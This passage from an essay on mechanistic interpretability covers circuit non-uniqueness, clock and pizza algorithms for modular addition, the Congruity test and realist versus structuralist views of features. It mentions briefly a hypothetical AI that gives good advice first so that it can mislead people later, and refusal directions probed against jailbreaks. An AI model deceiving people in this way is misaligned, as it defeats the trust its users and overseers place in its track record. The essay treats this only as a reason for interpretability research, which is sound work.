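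The circuits looked quite different. In the largest model, pairs of circuits for words of similar frequency shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, and pairs for words of different frequency shared 36.6%. Circuits for rare words were also larger in all but the smallest model. From the graphs alone, one might conclude that the models copy rare and common words differently.

But the edges that ACDC found for one frequency band helped almost as much with the others. In the largest model, adding them improved accuracy on the other bands 97% as much as on their own. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components. The tests found separate circuits in those models.

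The edges present in all five conditions recovered between 13.7% and 71.4% of the circuits' accuracy, with the lowest share in the largest model. The edges present in *most* conditions recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. So the strict overlap leaves out things the behaviour needs. If either of two routes can do a job and every circuit contains one of them, the overlap may contain neither. The circuits then share a requirement that at least one route be present, which a set of edges can't represent.

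Between 85% and 100% of the edges in the standard copying mechanism appeared in all five conditions. In this mechanism, some attention heads pass each word's identity to the next position. Others, called induction heads, use that information to find an earlier match for the current word and copy the word that followed it. One structural finding is that information about the preceding word must reach a component that looks for a match. This could have been false, but it held in every circuit ACDC returned.

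A core of shared components could be used for many behaviours, though, not just copying. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components tend to recur across examples of a task, but that removing them damages other tasks just as much. Removing circuits made of single neurons mostly damages their own task, but few of those neurons recur across examples.

### More explanations or stricter tests

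Méloux and colleagues consider whether having many explanations is a problem. Researchers who want to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that lets them do so. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics are a precedent from physics, since they describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that people who want a single explanation can get one just by choosing the smallest circuit. In their experiments, simplicity didn't narrow the explanations to one, and it seems odd to dismiss a completely different account of a network because it uses one more neuron. They prefer the stricter standard of causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify any omissions. They also suggest requiring an explanation to pass several different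 kinds of test.

Another reply is that the network may really have several circuits for the same behaviour. When Wang and colleagues disabled important heads in the IOI circuit, backup heads took over their function. Other researchers have seen later layers compensate for damage to earlier ones. If a network has several circuits for a behaviour, a method that always returned only one would be wrong about that network.

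Experiments on groups of neurons show how this can happen without a backup mechanism. The company Goodfire had reported that removing 18 neurons from a large language model changed its answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz ran a similar experiment on three smaller models, using 20 two-step questions. Each model answered 10 or 11 of them correctly and confidently enough to be useful, giving 32 cases. In each case, Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a run in which the model answered only the first step, such as naming the film's main character. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the final one in 28 of the 32 cases, while copying random neurons never did.

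Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer without the other. These non-overlapping "circuits" for one behaviour conflict less than they seem to, because the neurons' effects mostly added up, with each neuron contributing slightly less when combined with others.

A made-up example shows why many different groups of neurons can change the model's answer when their effects add. Suppose the model's preference for "Scar" starts at 3.5 and each of 12 neurons can reduce it by 1. Any four neurons are enough to change the answer, so there are 495 smallest groups, and many pairs of them don't overlap. If the preference starts at 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven out of 12 must overlap. The real results fit this pattern, with non-overlapping subsets in 13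 of the 15 cases where the initial preference was below 4 and in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher, although Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the data.

All 495 groups follow from one structural fact: the effects add, and the answer changes when their sum exceeds the preference. Reporting that sum avoids the arbitrary choice of one group of four as "the Simba circuit".

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses a related argument about circuits in general to prove that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. A large model has so many possible sets of edges that some very different sets must add up to almost the same output. If the model's top answer scores far enough above the alternatives, the small difference in output doesn't change the prediction. The proof shows that these circuits exist, but it doesn't show that they work as separate routes in the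 network.

Sometimes several algorithms fit because each is right about part of the data. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and tested whether it first added the first two, the last two, or the first and the third. Each algorithm fitted only partly from about the fifth layer to the tenth, and allowing different algorithms for different inputs gave a better fit. But this freedom can make a good fit less informative, because an algorithm is easier to fit when it specifies less about the intermediate steps. The algorithm that adds all three numbers in one step fitted perfectly in every layer, but it has no intermediate steps and so reveals almost nothing about how the model works.

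### Clocks and pizzas

We can also ask whether two networks use the same method. The best-known case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 7 = 3. Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on this task used trigonometry.

Their algorithm, now called the *clock*, places each number *a* on a circle at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). On a 12-hour face, *w* is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. The network multiplies the coordinates of the two points together in a way that adds the angles, which gives 450°. That is the same as 90°, where the 3 is. Each possible answer *c* then gets the logit

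cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which is highest for the right answer. The network does this for a few different values of *w*, called frequencies, and adds up the logits.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues described networks that work inside the circle instead. The *pizza* algorithm averages the two points. For 8 and 7, the average lies at 225°, halfway between them, and 0.97 of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling the angle gives 450° again, and so the answer is 3. The logit for *c* is now

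|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor is the average point's distance from the centre. If the two numbers are almost opposite each other, their average is near the centre and its angle has little influence. For two numbers 29 apart on a circle of 59, the factor is about 0.03 at the lowest frequency, which therefore contributes almost nothing, but above 0.99 at twice that frequency. A pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, so that when one contributes little, others can make up for it.

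The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLUs compute easily, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). A pizza network's logits also depend on how far apart *a* and *b* are, while a clock network's don't, so we can tell the two apart from their outputs even though both give the right answers.

Zhong and colleagues ran every input through a layer and established that it doubles the angle, but they did not explain how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes the layer as carrying out numerical integration, which approximates an area by adding up many small pieces.

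*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues instead that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify any number on a 12-hour clock face. Only 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4. A circle of 59 numbers doesn't divide evenly, but a neuron with frequency 15 completes a cycle about every 59/15 = 3.93 steps. If it responds strongly to one number, it also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below, so it records something close to a remainder after division by 4. Groups of neurons with different frequencies each narrow down the answer, and their summed logits identify it. The paper finds this pattern in both a pizza transformer and a clock transformer.

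Whether the two networks do "the same thing" therefore depends on what we compare.

| What we compare | Clock and pizza |
|---|---|
| The answer with the highest logit | Same |
| Combining approximate remainders | Same |
| How the logits vary with *a* − *b* | Different |
| Operations on the two points | Different (multiplying coordinates, or averaging and doubling the angle) |

These verdicts are compatible, and nothing in the networks singles out one row as correct, but some rows are more informative than others. Any network that has learned the task passes the test in the top row, even one that has memorised every sum. The claim about remainders is stronger, because a network that had memorised the sums need not contain neurons whose activity repeats at regular intervals.

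### Comparing networks without interpreting them

Researchers usually have to work out what each of two networks does before they can say that the two share an algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether they share one without writing the algorithm down.

They call a network an *implementation* of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes it. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. For approximate equivalence, they measure the distance between the two sets of implementations. They find the implementation in either set that is furthest from the other set, and use its distance from that other set.

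The definition works only at a fixed level of description, as the clocks and pizzas suggest. If the interpretation includes every detail of the circuit, it has a single implementation and almost nothing is equivalent to it. If it specifies only the inputs and outputs, every network that does the task implements it. The same thing happens if researchers may use any translation between the network and the interpretation, so Sun and Toneva restrict which translations are allowed.

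Their test, called Congruity, starts with two models. It makes variants of each by changing components outside the model's circuit, on the assumption that such changes leave the method of computation alone. It then asks whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model, where "closer" means that a linear map converts one set into the other with less error. If *s* is the share of comparisons in which the model's own variant is at least as close, the score is

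1 − |2*s* − 1|.

If the two models use the same method, the variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score falls to 0.5 if the variant is closer 75% of the time, and to 0 if it is always closer.

Sun and Toneva also prove that two nearly equivalent interpretations can't correspond to very different activations, and that similar activations limit how different the interpretations can be. The second limit becomes loose if the interpretations are so abstract that each can be implemented in very different ways.

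The researchers first tried Congruity on models whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. The researchers built each algorithm into a transformer and made 100 variants of it. Models with the same algorithm scored high. Models with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with models that used counting. The score therefore reflected partial similarity between algorithms as well as exact matches, even though the test was not given any information about which algorithms were sorts.

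Next they compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of different sizes on IOI. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit and the Pythia models share another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this is right, a researcher who wants to know how the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model does IOI could study the 160-million-parameter one instead. But two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

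They also compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts the next word. The score was 0.48 for words and punctuation in general, and higher for closing brackets and the marks that end sentences. That fits the idea that predicting such marks depends mostly on grammar, but because the baseline is 0.48, it is much weaker evidence than the IOI result.

Congruity supports an unusually pure structural claim, that two networks share some method, without identifying the method. It still faces some of the earlier problems, because making variants of a trained model requires knowing which components lie outside its circuit. For IOI, Sun and Toneva took the circuits from the same earlier studies whose conclusions they were checking. If those models have other circuits that would pass the same tests, some of the supposedly irrelevant components may belong to one of those circuits.

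## Whether the internal objects can be left out

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether they need to believe that the features and circuits they report are real. Some hold that an explanation of a network has to name real things inside it. Others think it is enough for an explanation to describe the relations among the network's states, make accurate predictions, or succeed at a practical task.

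### Realism and a second no-miracles argument

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the realist side. They count an explanation as mechanistic only if it describes the model itself and not the software around it, traces causes step by step, could turn out to be false, and is "ontic", meaning that the entities in it are real. As an example of a failure, they give the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This traces causes but isn't ontic, because there is no aether. By the same standard, Fresnel didn't explain how glass reflects light, although his equations were right.

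Features are harder to check than everyday objects such as bottles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to subatomic particles, which nobody sees directly, and admit that there may be no obvious test for whether a feature is real. So they adapt the no-miracles argument for scientific realism and use it twice.

They apply the no-miracles argument first to the network. If a network accurately predicts data it has never seen, it would be a miracle if its internal states corresponded to nothing in the world. They then apply the argument to the researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that these activations represent something, it would be another miracle for the explanation to have little to do with how the network works. They conclude that we should be realists about features "as variables of computation",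 and that such a network has one ideal explanation, which researchers are trying to uncover. They call this the *ur-explanation*.

Passing the tests is weak evidence for an explanation if wrong explanations often pass too. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 candidate explanations are right, and that all 100 pass. If 5% of the wrong ones also pass, that adds 495, and only about 17% of the explanations that pass are right. Philosophers have raised this problem for the original argument too, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to a 2016 version by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann that takes base rates into account. That version still requires an estimate of how often wrong explanations pass. In interpretability they seem to pass often, since a tiny XOR network had tens of thousands of explanations and Llama 3.1 could be made to add with a carry worth seven.

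Those explanations faced weaker tests than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's. They call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the network's own. This rules out rivals that only get the outputs right, but it doesn't rule out every rival. In the invented model with the plural direction, we can describe the relevant plane by *u*₁ and *u*₂, or by *v* and the direction perpendicular to it. The two descriptions name different variables but predict the same activations for every sentence, so they are equally faithful. The definition therefore gives no reason to think the ideal explanation is unique.

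Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's purposes and prior concepts. They endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that we can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that someone has to choose how to measure precision. The no-miracles argument supports what the successful explanations have in common, which is what Worrall thought it supported in physics. It can't support one explanation over others that succeed equally well, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi couldn't use it to defend the reply that the ur-explanation is unique and only our approximations to it vary.

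### The strong feature hypothesis

Someone can be a realist about features without thinking that a network consists of them. The more ambitious *strong feature hypothesis* is that every variable a network computes with is a direction in activation space, and that every such direction has a meaning we can understand on its own. If that were true, a complete catalogue of features would completely describe the network, and a safety team could check each entry. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's realism doesn't require this hypothesis, because they don't commit to any particular account of how networks represent features.

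A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, has argued against the strong hypothesis while accepting that networks represent many properties as directions. It is unclear, for one thing, what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" covers many breeds, and it is hard to say whether "greyhound" is a separate simple concept or a variation on "dog".

A variable can also have a clear job without standing for anything in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times has to keep count, and the count corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model keeps a count like this within a single pass through its layers, the texts that most activate the direction representing it may have nothing obvious in common. We would have to know the procedure to understand the variable, so labelling features one at a time would be the wrong way to find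 it. A variable's role can also vary with context. In some small Pythia models, latents that carried whether a noun was singular or plural in one circuit seemed to have narrower meanings when judged by the texts that activated them most.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation* argues against the assumption that a system which knows something must contain an explicit representation of it. A network might store the rule for how a knight moves in chess and look it up, but it would then need machinery to apply the rule. If that machinery also looked up stored rules, it would need further machinery, and so on. At some point the system must behave correctly without looking up a rule. Dennett calls such knowledge *tacit*, and a catalogue of features would not include it. On this view, circuits are more basic than features, which are sometimes a by-product of them.

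Even when a feature exists, naming it may explain little. "It has an Arabic feature" is a poor answer to how a model recognises Arabic, because the feature might respond to letters of the Arabic alphabet or depend on grammar, and these would be very different mechanisms.

These arguments concern what networks could be like, so they don't refute the strong hypothesis for any particular model. But they make it risky to rely on a catalogue for safety, because a dangerous tendency could be tacit. They also count against only one kind of realism. The weights and activations that produce tacit knowledge are as real as any others, and the model's moves really do depend on the knight's position, even if no single direction stands for the rule.

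### Coordinates instead of contents

Joshi and colleagues defend something close to structural realism. They argue that a proof that something is identifiable shows which structure we can recover from the evidence, but leaves open which things exist. They apply this to *causal representation learning*, which tries to recover the hidden causes behind data. Researchers in that field usually assume that there are true hidden variables, then prove that a method recovers them except for their order and scale. Joshi and colleagues would keep the proofs but treat the variables as coordinates. We can describe the same circle in Cartesian or polar coordinates, and neither set of coordinates is part of the circle.

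An older example is independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals, such as two voices picked up by two microphones. We can describe the task as recovering two hidden sources or, without mentioning sources, as finding the combinations of the two recordings that are as statistically independent as possible. Joshi and colleagues note that the two formulations are equivalent when the mixing is linear, so a claim about the recordings loses nothing by leaving out the sources.

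With voices, however, someone could walk into the room and count the speakers. The structural description is complete with respect to the recordings, but there is still a fact about how many people spoke. Joshi and colleagues account for this by tying identifiability to *affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson's word for the actions an environment makes possible for someone. Two descriptions that agree about every interaction available to us count as equivalent for our purposes, but a new kind of interaction may distinguish them.

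Identifiability can also bring back much of what the structuralist wanted to leave out. If the evidence fixes a set of variables except for their order and scale, every acceptable description contains the same variables, so calling them "the network's variables" adds very little. How much claims about structure differ from claims about objects therefore depends on the size of the equivalence class of acceptable descriptions.

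### Using features without believing in them

Constructive empiricism requires less belief than structural realism. Bas van Fraassen, who proposed it in 1980, held that a scientific theory only has to be right about what we can observe, and that scientists can accept a theory without believing its claims about anything else. As Joshi and colleagues apply this view, a researcher can use the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to predict and steer a model without claiming that the latents are the model's real concepts.

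In physics, the constructive empiricist and the structural realist disagree about whether to believe the equations for things nobody can observe. Their disagreement is harder to identify in a neural network, because researchers can read every weight and activation. A constructive empiricist can believe that changing an activation in a certain way changes the output, since researchers can observe both the change and the result. The constructive empiricist can then doubt only the researchers' division of the activation into features, which the structural realist doesn't believe in either.

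Pragmatists care whether an explanation helps. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that interpretability researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would contribute to a larger goal, and judge their methods by those tasks. They were reacting to the problem that reconstruction error, sparsity and the quality of a latent's description had all turned out to be weak evidence that an SAE had found anything the model had learned.

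Joshi and colleagues reply that this doesn't avoid questions about what is inside the model. A practice task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations under which a method would pass the task but fail at the real goal. For example, classifiers built on SAE latents have failed when the inputs changed, and edits to a model's knowledge have stopped working when someone rephrased the question.

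A pragmatist could accept all this and test methods on harder tasks with more varied inputs. Joshi and colleagues concede that extensive testing partly solves the problem. They think their own approach can predict which changes will make a method fail, but leave it to future work to show that it can do so in advance. For now, the pragmatist's record is at least as good as theirs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a different worry about relying on success alone. They imagine an AI that advises someone to buy a stock. The person could trust it because its earlier advice was good, or because its reasons make sense. A good record is weak evidence if the AI might have aims of its own, since a system that meant to mislead people later could give good advice first. This is a strong reason to look at causes inside the model. But we can find out whether the advice depends on the company's finances or on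 something else without knowing how many features carry the information.

### Relations need things to relate

The standard objection to structuralism is that a relation has to hold between things, so someone who believes in the relations seems committed to the things as well.

In physics, a structuralist has to answer this objection by saying something about electrons and fields. The answer is easier for neural networks, because nobody doubts that a network has inputs, weights, activations and outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who are realists about features, say that we already have complete formal knowledge of a network at this level. A full record of the network's computation on one input proves that the input gives that output, though the record is far too long to help anyone understand why. The claim "changing this part of the activation changes the verb" relates an activation to an output,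 and both exist. The structuralist leaves out only the features that are supposed to come between them.

Anyone who gives this reply has named some objects, so they no longer claim to know only structure. They have to name some, because if they named none, Newman's objection would apply and their claim would be nearly empty. Structuralists about networks can therefore leave out only the disputed internal objects.

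### An intervention has to change something

Experimenters have to pick out a direction, a subspace or a component and change it, because they can't intervene on a relation in general. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1983 that successful manipulation is the best reason for believing in unobservable things. Once physicists could spray electrons at a target to produce other effects, he thought, they had no serious reason to doubt that electrons were real. By the same reasoning, if adding a refusal direction to an activation makes the model refuse, the refusal direction must be real.

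Such a direction exists in the sense that the equator exists. A navigator can say exactly when a ship crosses the equator, but the equator isn't one of the things in the sea. Likewise, an experimenter can use any line in activation space to define an operation on the activations. The operation and its effect are real, but they don't show whether the line matters to the network apart from the experiment.

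Manipulation is also much easier in a neural network than in a physics laboratory. Researchers can overwrite any number with any other, and they can search through millions of operations until one has the effect they want. Sutter, Yao and colleagues obtained carries worth every value from 1 to 9 this way. Hacking's argument works for electrons because physicists rely on them in many different instruments, built for purposes other than showing that electrons exist.

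Something similar could happen with a direction. Suppose that changing *v* affected the verb, the pronouns and the spelling of the noun as a change of number should, that it affected nothing else, and that no part of *v*'s role ever varied on its own. The structuralist could still insist that *v* is only a way to define an operation, but there would be little point. "The model has a number feature" would then be a convenient summary of a long list of dependencies. Most of the risk in saying it would be gone, though someone could still read too much into the summary, such as the idea that nothing else in the model carries number.

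### Saying what a state is about

A claim that a direction represents honesty concerns the direction's content, or what the direction is about. Content seems to be more than structure, because the same pattern of dependencies might hold for a direction that represents formality.

The structuralist's best reply is to treat content as part of the relations. Joshi and colleagues point out that a label such as "honesty" for a direction in activation space comes from comparing one set of texts with another. If all the honest texts are also formal, the direction fits both labels, and a different comparison might support only one. They therefore want researchers to report the direction, the label and the set of comparisons together. A researcher who reports that a direction separates these honest texts from these dishonest ones is stating a relation between activations and inputs, not what the direction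 represents in every context.

That covers only correlation, but we can treat stronger tests in the same way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's tests for the three usual criteria of representation, which are information, use and the possibility of error. In the invented model, for example, patching in the plural value makes the model treat a singular subject as plural, so the activation can misrepresent number. All three criteria concern how inputs, activations and outputs depend on one another.

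I don't think this fully answers the objection.

The criteria test a property that someone has already chosen, and several properties may pass. Testing more varied nouns would distinguish some of the possible meanings of the plural direction, but others will remain however many nouns we add. Calling an output a mistake also requires a standard of correctness, which comes from the people who labelled the inputs. Structural claims can rule out many labels, but we need something more to choose among the rest.

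Both papers take seriously the possibility that models use concepts for which people have no word. Even when a state has no suitable label, a structural claim can describe what the state responds to and what it affects.

### A claim about refusal with nothing left over

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers keep their claims within the evidence by stating the quantity they are estimating (the *estimand*), the interventions they allow, and the equivalence class that the evidence leaves open. To choose the quantity, they use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *causal ladder*, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself support a claim on a higher one.

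Their example is a language model that refuses some harmful requests. The numbers here are invented. Out of 100 harmful requests, the model refuses 40. In 50 of the 100, the activation at some layer has a high value along a direction *v*, and the model refuses 36 of these and 4 of the rest. Refusal is therefore associated with the value along *v*, or in symbols, *p*(*y* | *h*) ≠ *p*(*y*), where *y* is whether the model refuses and *h* is the value along *v*. This supports the claim that we can predict refusal from this layer, but not that the layer produces it.

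Next, the researchers set the value along *v* to the same high number for all 100 requests, and the model refuses 80. This estimates *p*(*y* | do(*h* = high)), where "do" means that they set the value instead of waiting for it to occur. The result supports the claim that intervening here changes how often the model refuses these requests. It doesn't show that *v* is *the* refusal mechanism, or how the model will respond to a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals).

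A counterfactual claim concerns one request, such as whether the model would have refused a particular successful jailbreak if the value along *v* had been high. The two refusal rates don't determine the answer, because they are compatible with very different patterns of refusal across individual requests.

| | Refused both times | Started refusing | Stopped refusing | Complied both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
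| One possibility | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Another possibility | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 |

In both rows the model refuses 40 requests before the intervention and 80 after it. But in the second row the intervention also makes the model comply with 20 requests it had refused, which a safety team would want to know.

Pearl's method for counterfactuals has three steps. We work out the background conditions from what actually happened, change the variable of interest, and predict the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that ordinary patching performs only the second step, so they regard most counterfactual claims in interpretability as unsupported.

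That seems too strict for a question about a single activation. Researchers can run the same network on the same prompt, with the same random choices, and change only the value along *v*, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. The network then supplies both the background conditions and the prediction. It is harder to determine whether the model would have refused *if it had recognised that the request was harmful*. To answer that, we have to know which activations amount to recognising harm, which depends on the disputed question of what an activation is about.

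Following the recipe, the researchers might write: "On these 100 requests, setting the value along *v* at this layer to this number raises the refusal rate from 40% to 80%. Other directions may have the same effect, and the result doesn't show whether *v* combines several variables." This claim is less exciting than "we found the refusal feature", but another team could check every part of it.

How much the equivalence class matters depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a simple classifier needs a representation only up to an invertible linear map and a shift, because the classifier can adjust to either. They propose that steering needs the right subspace for the concept, but not particular directions within it, and that editing a single piece of knowledge needs the individual elements. They ask other researchers to find out what is enough in practice. If these proposals are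 right, researchers can do monitoring and much steering without committing to individual features, but precise editing nearly requires that commitment.

### How papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues used the same ladder in their pilot study of how papers word their claims. Of the claims they could score, 53.5% were worded on a higher rung than the method. Most were one rung too high, typically claims about "the circuit" based on patching. Another 12.4% were two rungs too high, such as claims based on a probe that a model "encodes" something.

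Lack of space in abstracts doesn't seem to be the cause, since the rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere. It averaged 64% in papers about finding circuits and 35% in applied papers. One of the two papers cited as good examples described probes for monitoring Google's Gemini models. It reported that the probes "may be promising" and that some fail to generalise, which are claims about how well a tool works.

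The exact percentage deserves little weight. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main judgements with some human checking. When seven language models repeated the exercise with fixed instructions, their estimates ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, and Opus's was 41.9%. All seven agreed on the rung of a claim's wording only about a third of the time. The study also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes", and a paper got no credit for adding later that other circuits might exist.

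The study's scoring rules put the word "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to researchers classes "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. If a researcher trained a probe and wrote that a layer encodes number, the sentence would satisfy the checklist but count as two rungs too strong under the scoring rules. This inconsistency is better evidence for the paper's main criticism, that these words have no settled meaning, than for any particular figure.

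Strongly worded claims can also be well supported. One paper used to calibrate the scoring claimed to have fully reverse-engineered a network's algorithm, and several groups have since replicated its findings. The study measures what a reader might wrongly conclude from a sentence, not whether the research behind it is sound.

### What it would take to find a global workspace

The recipe is most useful for claims with a memorable name. In the 1980s, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the mind has a *global workspace*, a limited-capacity store whose contents become available to many specialised processes at once. Suppose researchers claim that a subspace *S* in the middle layers of a language model is a global workspace.

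Part of this claim is about roles and relations. In any transformer, even one with random weights, every later layer can read what earlier layers have added to the main list of activations. "Available to many processes" therefore has content only if many processes actually *use* what is in *S*. The researchers could count how many of 20 unrelated tasks show an appropriate change in the model's answer when *S* takes its value from another prompt, and compare this with the count for other subspaces of the same size. To test for limited capacity, they could give the model more and more items to keep track of, and measure whether each new item weakens the effect of patching the earlier ones.

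The allowed interventions would be swaps within *S* at the stated layers. The equivalence class would include every choice of axes inside *S* and any other subspace that gave the same results. A positive result would be an interesting structural fact that could easily have been false.

The claim that the model has a global workspace is stronger than this. It suggests one store with a definite boundary, so it would be in doubt if two subspaces with little overlap passed the same tests, or if the results changed gradually as researchers made *S* larger. It also brings in Baars's aim of explaining consciousness. The experiments would measure how widely the model uses some information and how much of it fits, and someone could accept all those measurements without believing that the model is conscious of anything.
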